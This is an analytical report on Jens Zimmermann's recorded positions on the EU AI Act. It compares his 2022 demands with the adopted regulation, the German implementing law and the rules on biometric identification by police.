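# Jens Zimmermann's assessment of the EU AI Act as adopted

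## Who Zimmermann is and what he is on record as saying

Jens Zimmermann is a Social Democrat (SPD) who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from October 2013 to March 2025. He was digital policy spokesman for the SPD's parliamentary group while the European Union negotiated and adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Few statements by him about the Act are known. He put his name to one press release about it, in April 2022, when only a first draft existed. Two colleagues, Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, signed the group's assessments of the outcome.

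Zimmermann comes from Groß-Umstadt in southern Hesse. He entered parliament through the SPD's state list, won the Odenwald constituency in 2021 and lost it in February 2025 to the Christian Democrat Patricia Lips. He specialised in finance and digital policy and served on the committees for both. After the 2021 election he led the SPD's side of the digital policy working group in the talks that produced the traffic-light coalition of the SPD, Greens and liberal FDP. He was therefore a senior figure in the field and probably had a view of the AI Act.

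The rapporteurs on the AI Act, however, were Marvi and Zorn, not Zimmermann. A spokesman represents the group across a whole field, which for Zimmermann ran from telephone masts to the law on online platforms. A rapporteur (in German, *Berichterstatter*) has charge of a single file within such a field, follows the drafts and usually puts the group's questions when a committee takes the file up. One person can hold both roles on different subjects. Zimmermann, for example, was also the SPD group's rapporteur on measures against money laundering. Later releases on the Act carry Marvi's and Zorn's names because they were its rapporteurs, which is ordinary and not a sign of disagreement.

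### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes a risk-based approach, so the duties on an AI system grow with the risk of its use. The European Commission usually describes four levels. The Act bans uses at the top level, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse in an unrelated matter. Next come high-risk systems, which suppliers may sell only if the systems meet set requirements. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German network of AI experts, these include products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The third level carries transparency duties. For example, the maker of a chatbot must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, faces almost no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models,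 the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

Kilian Groß, a Commission official, told the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 May 2024 that regulation should never go further than the risk, according to the Bundestag's minutes. He also pointed out that the Act takes effect without needing a national law, and that member states may add stricter rules only where the Act expressly allows it.

The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, and the trilogue, the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, ended in a political deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the Bundestag's digital committee, spoke of a 38-hour marathon when her committee met four days later (Bundestag, *Protokoll der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). On 2 February 2024 the member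 states' ambassadors approved the text in Coreper, the committee that prepares the Council's decisions. The vote was unanimous, according to a German justice ministry announcement quoted in a podcast by ZEVEDI (2024), a Hessian centre for responsible digitalisation. The European Parliament approved the text in March and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its bans due to apply six months later and most other duties after that.

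As a member of the Bundestag, Zimmermann had no vote at any of these steps, so there is no recorded vote on the AI Act, normally the first place to look for a politician's position on a law. He could press his own government, which had a seat in the Council, or speak in public. The remaining evidence is press releases, speeches and interviews.

### Who signed what, 2022 to 2024

The SPD group's working party on digital affairs put out six releases on the Act between April 2022 and February 2024.

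Zimmermann signed the first, the SPD group's (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion) *KI-Verordnung*, dated 1 April 2022. His name comes first, as digital policy spokesman, followed by Marvi's, as the responsible rapporteur. They welcomed the risk-based approach, asked the federal government to work in Brussels for a law that would allow innovation and protect fundamental rights, and drew red lines at social scoring and biometric identification in public space.

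The statement is a single quotation attributed jointly to Zimmermann and one other person, so readers can't tell who drafted which sentence. A press officer may have drafted all of it. But Zimmermann put his name to the whole text, so every sentence can be attributed to him, as long as it isn't presented as something he said alone.

The bigger limitation is the date, because Zimmermann and Marvi were commenting on the Commission's draft, which changed a great deal afterwards. They wrote about what the law should contain and the conditions under which it could succeed. According to the Bundestag's minutes, Patrick Glauner, a professor of artificial intelligence who gave evidence at the hearing of May 2024, told the committee that the text had grown from 120 pages to 450 and that the first version had not dealt with large language models or generative AI at all. ChatGPT appeared eight months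 after the April release. The release is therefore no evidence of Zimmermann's view on general-purpose models, one of the most disputed parts of the final negotiations. It is better evidence on the subjects already in the draft, though it shows what he wanted and not what he later thought he had got.

Marvi and Zorn spoke for the group from the autumn of 2022. On 26 September, the day of a public hearing on the Act, they published the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022). It responded to a compromise proposal from the Czech government, which then chaired the Council. The group shared the German government's worry that the proposal would loosen the criteria for high-risk systems. On 18 January 2023 Marvi and Zorn presented twelve points to guide the group in following the negotiations, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023).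 They published a second release with the same main title, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), on 14 June, the day the European Parliament voted on its position.

All three of these releases quote each rapporteur separately, so each statement can be attributed to one of them. Zorn, for instance, warned in June 2023 that the trilogue must not water down Parliament's bans. Both men also used "we as the SPD group" or a similar phrase, and in those places they claimed to speak for their colleagues, including Zimmermann, who is not quoted in any of the three.

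The last two releases matter most for the Act as adopted, and for these Marvi and Zorn returned to a single joint text. They published the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023) on 10 December 2023, a day after the trilogue deal. They called the agreement a great success but regretted that it did not fully ban real-time biometric identification. The headline used the word "verabschiedet" (passed) several months before the Act was passed.

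The government did not have the wording yet either. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry told the digital committee on 13 December that he did not officially have the text and expected it around Christmas. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economics ministry, said the government was leaning towards a positive view, subject to seeing the full text. Both statements are in the Bundestag's minutes of that meeting. Marvi and Zorn may have had drafts from colleagues in Brussels, but it is safer to treat their December verdict as a reaction to the reported outline of a deal.

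Of the six releases, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024) comes closest to an SPD verdict on the law that entered into force. Marvi and Zorn issued it on 2 February 2024, the day of the ambassadors' vote, when the compromises were known. They argued that the Act should pass despite those compromises and that dropping it would be fatal. They also wanted Germany to use the room the Act leaves for stricter national rules.

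The release is good evidence of the SPD group's official line, and very good evidence of what Marvi and Zorn were willing to defend in public. Zimmermann did not sign it, so it supports only an inference about his view. That inference is somewhat stronger than it would be for a colleague who worked on agriculture, because the release came from the working party in his own field. As a spokesman, he would have had the standing and the occasion to object if he had thought the group's line badly wrong. It therefore seems unlikely that he opposed the Act outright.

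Beyond that, the evidence quickly becomes weak. Groups publish common positions so that members with somewhat different opinions can accept them. A member who was delighted with the result could agree with "Yes, in spite of the compromises", and so could one who accepted it reluctantly. Zimmermann did not sign the text, so we cannot tell from it which of the compromises troubled him, if any did.

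### His own words after the trilogue deal

Zimmermann was a member of the digital committee, which led the Bundestag's work on the AI Act. At its meeting of 13 December 2023, the first after the deal, he spoke only on procedure. Marvi put the SPD's first questions on the Act. In the second round, Zorn asked whether the government planned stricter national rules on biometric identification and which authority would supervise AI in Germany. According to the Bundestag's minutes, Zorn got no firm answer to either question. He then broke off because he had to leave for the finance committee.

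The hearing of 15 May 2024, six days before the Council's final vote, was much the same. Marvi asked Lajla Fetic, one of the expert witnesses, how much of the supervision Germany should centralise. Zorn asked Oliver Suchy of the trade union federation DGB about employees' say when firms introduce AI, and asked Groß how far the Commission had got with its new AI Office. The Bundestag's minutes show that the SPD's questions in both rounds came from the rapporteurs. By this stage the members were discussing how to carry out the Act in Germany and hardly discussed whether it was a good law.

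The Bundestag debated a Christian Democratic motion to strengthen AI as a key technology on 28 June 2024. Its *Stenografischer Bericht, 179. Sitzung* (2024) lists three Social Democrats as speakers, Holger Mann, Armand Zorn and Holger Becker, but not Zimmermann.

Zimmermann did speak in the plenary that year on related subjects. On 18 January he was the first SPD speaker on the German bill to implement the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 147. Sitzung*, 2024). On 11 October he closed the debate on a bill to speed up the building of telecommunications networks (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 192. Sitzung*, 2024). Neither debate was about AI, although speakers can bring up other laws. This fits the division of labour on the AI Act, which the spokesman left to the two colleagues in charge of it.

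No assessment of the adopted AI Act by Zimmermann himself has turned up for the period from the trilogue deal in December 2023 to the end of 2024. He may still have given one. Members of parliament talk to trade journals and news sites, write on their own websites and comment in passing on their colleagues' files, and a digital policy spokesman would have had many invitations to do so in the year the Act passed. An interview from the spring of 2024 would be better evidence of his view than all the SPD group's releases together, and if one is found, it should replace the inferences drawn from them.

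Until then, three things can be established with different degrees of confidence. Zimmermann's expectations of the law are on record from April 2022, under his signature. Marvi and Zorn have put the SPD group's judgement of the result on record. Comparing the adopted text with the expectations Zimmermann signed shows which of them it met, and therefore where he had grounds to be satisfied or disappointed. There is so far no statement from him to establish whether he actually was.

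## The balance between innovation and fundamental rights

Zimmermann and Marvi backed the risk-based approach in April 2022 and said it should apply particularly when the state uses AI. They treated innovation and fundamental rights as goals that support each other. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion release, they argued that the law could succeed only if it created trust.

Zimmermann and Marvi took the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as their model. They said it had become a gold standard for many countries, and they hoped the AI Act would also set a worldwide standard. The GDPR has a worse reputation among German firms. When the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, Bitkom (2024), the association of Germany's digital industry, warned the government against repeating the GDPR's mistakes and making national rules so strict that firms had no room to innovate. These views can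 both be right, because Bitkom was criticizing how Germany applied the GDPR, while Zimmermann and Marvi were praising its influence abroad.

"Innovation and fundamental rights" is a loose standard. Neither man wrote how much of one he would give up for the other, so supporters of almost any compromise could claim that it met the standard. The two men's concrete demands are easier to check.

| Demand of April 2022 | Final rule | Degree of fulfilment |
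|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for riskier uses, including by the state | Bans (Article 5), requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), extra duties for public bodies (Articles 27 and 49) | Largely met |
| Public register of AI systems | EU database of high-risk systems (Articles 49 and 71), with a closed section for police and migration | Partly met |
| Right to explanation | Article 86, for decisions that rest on most high-risk systems in sensitive uses | Largely met |
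| Right to correction | None in the AI Act | Not met |
| Early national authority | Article 70, with a deadline of 2 August 2025 | Met in July 2026, a year late |

### Register, explanation and correction

Zimmermann and Marvi wanted a register so that people affected by AI, especially in public administration, would know where it is used. The Act creates an EU database for the high-risk systems in Annex III, its list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and credit. Under the wording now in force, in the European Commission's *Article 49*, the provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must register the system. A public authority must also register that it uses the system, but a private company need not. Someone claiming benefits could therefore look up whether the authority uses a high-risk system, but a job applicant could not look up which firms do. An ordinary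 chatbot on a town hall's website does not have to be registered.

This comes fairly close to meeting a demand that centred on public administration. The big gap is in policing, migration, asylum and border control. High-risk systems in these fields go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities may see, and even those entries hold less information. *Annex II*, a marked-up version of the Act's annexes by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, shows which details these entries can omit. Secrecy is obviously useful in police work, since a suspect might learn from an entry how to avoid a system, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know that an asylum office uses one. The state also has great power over people in these fields, and Zimmermann and Marvi had singled out the state.

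The right to explanation is stronger. Article 86 of the Act lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, and EU or national law can restrict it further.

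Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, predicts that it will have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The consumer federation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision. Otherwise, a company could send a few general sentences about its software that do not help the customer understand the decision.

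The Act contains no right to correction. How much that matters depends on what Zimmermann and Marvi meant by "Korrektur", which they did not explain. If they meant correcting wrong personal data, people already had that right under the GDPR in 2022, so the demand added little. If they meant correcting the decision itself, the omission matters. The GDPR lets people contest some decisions that a machine takes alone, but many employers and authorities keep a human in the process. A rejected applicant whose degree the software misread can have the record corrected. The AI Act lets that applicant complain to the supervisory authority but does not entitle them to a new decision.

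### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a private logistics firm buys software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The software is high-risk under Article 6(2) because Annex III includes systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Such systems are included because the ranking may determine who gets an interview, and software trained on past hiring decisions can repeat past discrimination.

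Most of the work falls on the provider, which must identify and reduce risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. The provider must then assess whether the product meets these requirements, and register it. It may do that assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. The SPD group had asked for more. In a September 2022 release by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, Marvi called independent assessment of high-risk systems central. Zorn asked for independent checks the following January. The April 2022 release does not mention independent assessment, so the Act falls short of the group's position but not of anything Zimmermann signed.

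The logistics firm is a deployer under the Act. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's guide, its main duties are to follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight, look after the quality of the data and monitor how the system runs. If a risk appears, it must inform those concerned and suspend the system. Before using such a system at work, an employer must also tell the staff affected and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Applicants are not yet staff, but deployers must also inform people when they use a high-risk system to take decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, another law firm's guide. In September 2022, Marvi had demanded that people learn they are dealing with AI, using job applications as an example, and the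 group got what it wanted on this point.

The provider might try to use Article 6(3), which exempts a system from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A tool that only copies names, dates and qualifications from applications into a table could plausibly qualify. The ranking software would not qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and scoring candidates on their suitability is profiling. The provider also could not easily split the product and exempt the part that reads the documents. According to Freshfields, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines exempt only components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

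The exemption's weak point is that the provider decides whether it applies. Marvi had warned in September 2022 that looser classification would open a "back door" for providers of risky applications, and Article 6(3) comes closest to one in the final text. The provider must document its reasoning and register the exempted system, which at least gives the authorities something to check. The Commission proposed dropping this registration in November 2025. Parliament and the Council refused and only shortened the form, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

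### Help for innovation and industry's objections

Zimmermann and Marvi did not explain in April 2022 how the law should make innovation possible. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion did so in its February 2024 release, in which Marvi and Zorn named regulatory sandboxes, free research on AI and legal certainty for firms.

Under Article 57, a sandbox is a supervised setting where a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests under real conditions. Data protection authorities take part if the system processes personal data. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. The maker of the ranking software would find out before launch whether its bias checks are adequate. The scheme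 seems most useful to small firms without a legal department. The number of firms that can take part will depend on the authority's staff, and each member state has to run only one sandbox.

Article 2 exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts most testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real conditions. A university team could build a ranking model to study discrimination without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption would end once an employer used the same model to choose between real job applicants.

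Legal certainty is the hardest of the three to find in practice. One law for the whole EU ought to be easier to follow than 27 national ones, and the KI Bundesverband's *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024) credits the Act with giving firms clarity. The KI Bundesverband, which represents about 450 AI companies, called the Act a compromise with acceptable elements, but criticised its definition of AI and its requirements for high-risk systems, and said it could still turn into a "bureaucratic monster". Bitkom was harsher and said the Act left many decisive questions open.

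Bitkom still held this view more than two years later. In *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), published two days before the new transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, it complained that firms had in effect had no time to prepare because central guidelines had appeared only shortly before. Both associations speak for companies that would bear the costs, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat. Bitkom's remark in 2024 that only 13 percent of German companies used AI is also not evidence against the Act, since none of its duties applied yet. But the EU largely conceded the point about uncertainty when it revised the Act in 2026, admitting that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made the burden on firms heavier than expected.

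Better guidelines will not settle the part of the dispute that concerns the Act's substance. The KI Bundesverband disliked the definition of AI. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, Marvi wanted in January 2023 to keep that definition wide and to prevent any dilution of the high-risk category. Both associations also wanted Germany to avoid stricter rules of its own, whereas Marvi and Zorn wanted such rules, for instance to protect employees. Article 2(11) allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Zimmermann's position on this dispute is unknown. He signed a release calling for "smart, balanced" regulation, which is compatible with either side's view.

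### Supervision in Germany

Zimmermann and Marvi wanted Germany to set up a national authority to monitor AI systems early, as some other countries were doing. Article 70 made this a duty by requiring each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors. The German government's bill in the Bundestag gives the deadline as 2 August 2025.

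Germany missed the deadline. The Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes this to the early end of the traffic-light coalition. That is probably the main reason, though hardly a full excuse. In February 2024, nine months before the coalition broke up, Marvi and Zorn had already called the staffing of the authority one of their most pressing issues. The digital ministry's draft law came only in September 2025, after the deadline. The SPD was in government throughout, first under Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, and from May 2025 as the junior partner of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU).

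The cabinet approved the bill on 10 February 2026. Four months later the Bundestag's digital committee backed an amended version, with CDU/CSU and SPD in favour, the far-right AfD and the Greens against, and the Left abstaining, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The law, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks, Germany's main authority for the AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency takes complaints from the public and oversees certain systems for managing workers. It is also setting up the German sandbox, which EU rules require to be running by August 2027.

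Germany thus has the authority that Zimmermann and Marvi asked for more than four years earlier, but it shares supervision with other regulators. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in finance, and the media authorities of the federal states supervise it in the media. In education and social services, 16 state authorities remain responsible, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), although a state may hand its task to the Bundesnetzagentur. This arrangement spares firms a new regulator where they already have one, but the same system could pass in one state and fail in another. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, Bitkom welcomed the law as a gain in legal certainty but warned of such a patchwork. The committee added a first review of the arrangement within 18 months, so the Bundestag should have some evidence by early 2028.

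On the rights side, the committee provided for a national register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure but closed it to the public, which adds to the gaps in the EU database. According to its opening section, the *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) deals with authorities, support for innovation and fines. The stricter protection for employees that Marvi and Zorn had wanted would need a separate law.

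### The revision of 2026 and the SPD's letter

The EU's revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, two days before the German law. Most importantly, it delays the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. It also tightens the Act in one place by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

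For the applicants in the example, the delay means 16 more months without the Act's main protections. The wait could be much longer if the provider puts the ranking software on the market before December 2027, because the provider and its private customers are then exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities are treated more strictly and must comply by August 2030 even if nobody alters them. That fits Zimmermann and Marvi's wish for strictness towards the state, although the date is late.

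The delay does not formally cover the articles on registration and explanation, which have applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have little effect so far, because both depend on a system being high-risk, and the EU postponed the rules for deciding which systems are.

AI in machinery caused a dispute inside the German government. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, wanted looser rules for industrial AI. SPD lawmakers wrote to German members of the European Parliament, urging them to oppose changes that would weaken the Act, according to *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* (2026), in which the civil-society project CADE summarizes a report by the news site Euractiv. The lawmakers argued that exempting individual sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, particularly for consumers.

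They lost on machinery, which the revision takes out of the Act's main high-risk rules and leaves to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, to apply by August 2028. Other regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, stay under the Act, but the Commission may lift individual requirements where a sector's own law protects people at least as well.

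Zimmermann had left parliament a year before these events, and nothing links him to the letter. The machinery rule is not clearly a step back from the position he signed in 2022. He and Marvi asked for stricter rules where the risk is greater, but did not insist that every rule be in the same law. The machinery rule is consistent with that principle if the Commission's requirements for machines turn out to be as strict as the Act's, but weaker requirements would mean lighter rules for a dangerous machine than for software that sorts job applications.

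## The limits on biometric surveillance

In the April 2022 release of the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, Zimmermann and Marvi drew two red lines, against social scoring and against biometric identification systems for face recognition in public spaces. The AI Act bans social scoring but does not fully ban the biometric systems.

The two men did not use the word "ban". They also did not say whether they meant only live identification or recordings too, or whether the limit covered only the police or companies as well. Read plainly, their statement means that nobody should run face recognition on people in public. That reading fits the agreement the SPD, Greens and FDP had reached four months earlier. According to *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), by the digital rights network EDRi, the three parties wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition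 in public and rejected biometric recording for surveillance. Zimmermann had helped negotiate that agreement, and the red line he signed was already government policy.

### Live identification by the police

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the Act has banned real-time biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The ban does not cover private companies, so the GDPR would be the main constraint on a supermarket that wanted to recognise known shoplifters at the door.

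The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the article, and in German parliamentary papers, the police may use the technology where strictly necessary:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
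- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The exception for suspects is probably the broadest. The offences in Annex II range from terrorism and murder to armed robbery and environmental crime. The four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence for the offence, so a particular suspect may face much less.

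The police may search only for a particular person and must limit the search in time and place. According to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to Article 5, they must also assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case, they may start immediately and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

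Even then, police can do any of this only if their member state passes its own law allowing it. That law may allow everything the Act permits or only part of it. In a state that passes no such law, the full ban remains.

### A kidnapped child in a railway station

If someone kidnapped an eight-year-old girl and the police thought the kidnapper would take her through a large railway station, the exception for victims would clearly cover the search for her. But Germany's Federal Police, who guard the railways, had no national law allowing such a search until the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved a new Federal Police Act in September 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) contains the relevant section, 31b.

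A senior Federal Police official, such as the head of a regional directorate, applies to the local court. The application must describe the facts and name the girl, the photo and its origin, the station, the length of the search and the software. The judge can approve a search of up to 72 hours and extend it by up to 72 hours at a time. In urgent cases, the official can order the search first but must apply to the court within 24 hours. The order lapses if the court has not confirmed it within 24 hours. This confirmation deadline is stricter than the AI Act, which sets a deadline only for the request.

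The software turns the girl's photo into a template, a set of numbers that describes her face. It does the same with the faces on the station's cameras and looks for a match. It may use only live pictures, and the police may not link the file to other databases. Two trained officers check each match separately, or one officer if the danger is immediate. The police may not store the data from a wrong match. They must later report the application and the court's decision to the data protection commissioner and to the supervisory chamber for AI.

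Few people would object to finding the girl this way, but the software has to scan everyone else too. If 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, officers will have to check 100 false alarms. In the Left party's motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) cite a 2017 trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station as evidence that such errors add up. They also warn that the software is less reliable for women and people with dark skin. Officers should catch many of these errors when they check the matches, but by then the software has already scanned the travellers.

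If the girl is safe but the kidnapper is on the run, the AI Act would allow a live search for him, because kidnapping is on the Annex II list. The Bundestag left the general exception for suspects out of the German law, which would allow the search only if he still posed an urgent danger to someone's life or the case met one of the law's other conditions on security and terrorism.

The German wording looks wider than the AI Act's in one respect, because it also allows a search to avert an urgent danger to the existence or security of the federation or a state. The Act's exceptions do not mention such a danger, so the police will presumably also have to show a threat to life or physical safety, or a threat of terrorism.

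### Searching recordings

If a live search fails, the police may want to search earlier recordings. Article 26(10) sets much weaker limits on this retrospective biometric identification than those on live searches.

| | Live pictures, Article 5(1)(h) | Recordings, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with exceptions | Permission under the rules for high-risk systems |
| Offences for which the police may seek a suspect | Annex II offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
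| Approval | Court or independent authority, beforehand; in urgent cases, request within 24 hours | Court or administrative authority, with a request beforehand or within 48 hours; none for the first identification of a suspect |
| National law under the AI Act | Necessary for any use | Optional, to set stricter limits |
| Start of application | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, after the revision of 2026 |

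If the recordings show an unknown man leading the girl to a train, the Act lets the police run his face through a database without anyone's approval, because they are identifying a suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. Once they know his name, they need approval to trace him through a week of recordings from other stations.

The rule seems reasonable for a kidnapping, but it also applies to minor offences, which is the main complaint in Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*. Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, warned that cities could use face recognition against homeless people for trespassing, or against graffiti sprayers. He added that the Act did not rule out its use on demonstrators. The Act requires a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, so the police could not identify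 a whole crowd out of curiosity. But a single smashed window at a demonstration could be enough to allow a search for the person who broke it.

The German justice ministry had expected a stricter rule. On 13 December 2023 its official Klaus Meyer-Cabri told the Bundestag's digital committee that, as far as the ministry had heard, a judge would have to approve retrospective use too. He called this an important barrier against loopholes, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). The full text that the Council had nine days later was weaker. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports the objection of Svenja Hahn, a German liberal in the European Parliament, that the police could now use the technology on recordings without court approval, contrary to what the negotiators had agreed. Her criticism is right about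 identifying an unknown man in a recording, but slightly too sweeping for the final Act, which still requires approval for tracing a known suspect, although an administrative authority can give it.

The border between the two rules is also unclear. The Act treats short delays as real time so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it sets no limit in seconds. Police in Saxony have used a system, PerIS, that films drivers and passengers and can process their faces after a few seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*. That probably still counts as real time, but a delay of an hour would be harder to classify.

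Meyer-Cabri told the committee that the German government had always wanted to ban live identification but allow identification from recordings. Its goal in Brussels was therefore narrower than the coalition agreement and, at least on a plain reading, narrower than Zimmermann and Marvi's red line, which made no exception for recordings.

### Did the Act prevent mass surveillance?

In an SPD-Bundestagsfraktion release of 10 December 2023, before the text changed, Marvi and Zorn regretted that there was no ban on real-time identification. They added that the European Parliament had at least prevented mass surveillance in the EU, because the law named the permitted uses and so excluded blanket use.

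Marvi and Zorn mentioned searches for victims and the defence against terrorist threats, but left out searches for suspects of serious crimes. That exception was not a late addition, since Biometric Update describes the December deal as limited to a defined list of crimes, and Meyer-Cabri spoke of exceptions for serious crimes three days after the release. A press release has to be short, but this one would have led readers to think that the police could look only for victims and terrorists, and the police may well want to use the missing exception most.

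Whether the claim about mass surveillance is true depends on what the term means. The Act forbids the police from using live footage to constantly identify everyone who walks past a camera, but it allows scanning thousands of faces to find one person, as the station example shows.

Breyer thought the Act could allow even constant surveillance. More than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for offences on the Act's list, and he argued that the police could use these warrants to justify permanent face recognition in any public space. This seems to exaggerate what the text allows. The police need a separate reason for each person and place, and a court should ask why someone wanted in Lisbon is likely to be in Kassel. But the Act sets no maximum length for a search and no limit on how many the police may run at once. In a country with a permissive law and compliant judges,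 surveillance could come fairly close to what Breyer described.

The claim is weakest on recordings, which Marvi and Zorn did not discuss. A city that has many cameras and stores footage for a long time could reconstruct a person's movements without using live identification. The Act would require a link to an offence, but the offence would not have to be serious.

The justice ministry was more positive. Meyer-Cabri told the committee that a strict ban had found no majority in the Council, where most governments disagreed with Germany and France was worried about security at the coming Olympic Games. He said the strong limits on live identification, including the need for a judge's approval and a ban on identifying anyone except the target, came very close to the full ban Germany had wanted. He also expected that member states could set stricter rules. Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat,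 disagreed in the same meeting. According to the Bundestag's minutes, he called the result the "worst of both worlds", partly because it would create an infrastructure for biometric recognition.

Civil-society groups made much the same argument about infrastructure. On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, 17 organisations published AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), an open letter to the members of the Bundestag. They included Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club and the Catholic charity Caritas. They argued that the exceptions invited governments to expand surveillance, and that people who felt watched would no longer use their freedoms without fear. They asked the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification, live or retrospective.

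This argument is stronger than Breyer's because it does not depend on the police breaking the rules. Once a station has the cameras and the software, a later parliament can add offences to the national law, within the Act's limits, without any new equipment. The letter was also addressed to Zimmermann, as a member of the Bundestag, but no reply from him is known.

### From stricter rules to new powers

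The SPD group had already promised to act. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion release of February 2024, Marvi and Zorn called for stricter national rules, including better protection against remote biometric identification.

A ban on biometric surveillance still looked possible in the summer. Activists called for one at a Bundestag hearing in June on the Federal Data Protection Act. Eike Richter, a legal expert at the Hamburg police academy, saw no constitutional obstacle to a ban and thought the constitution might even require it. According to heise online's *Police & activists support banning facial recognition*, the coalition agreed that it did not want to use the loopholes left by the AI Act. But the government's bill contained no ban.

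In August the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, a Social Democrat, proposed letting the police compare pictures of suspects with photos on the internet. The proposal was partly inspired by the case of Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction terrorist group. The police had sought her for 30 years, and a journalist had identified her in Facebook photos using the face search engine PimEyes. A detectives' association argued that the police should be able to use the same tools as investigative journalists. D64 (2024), an association for progressive digital policy, replied that the plan would in effect lead to total surveillance of public space, because the police could search every holiday photo on social media for chance matches.

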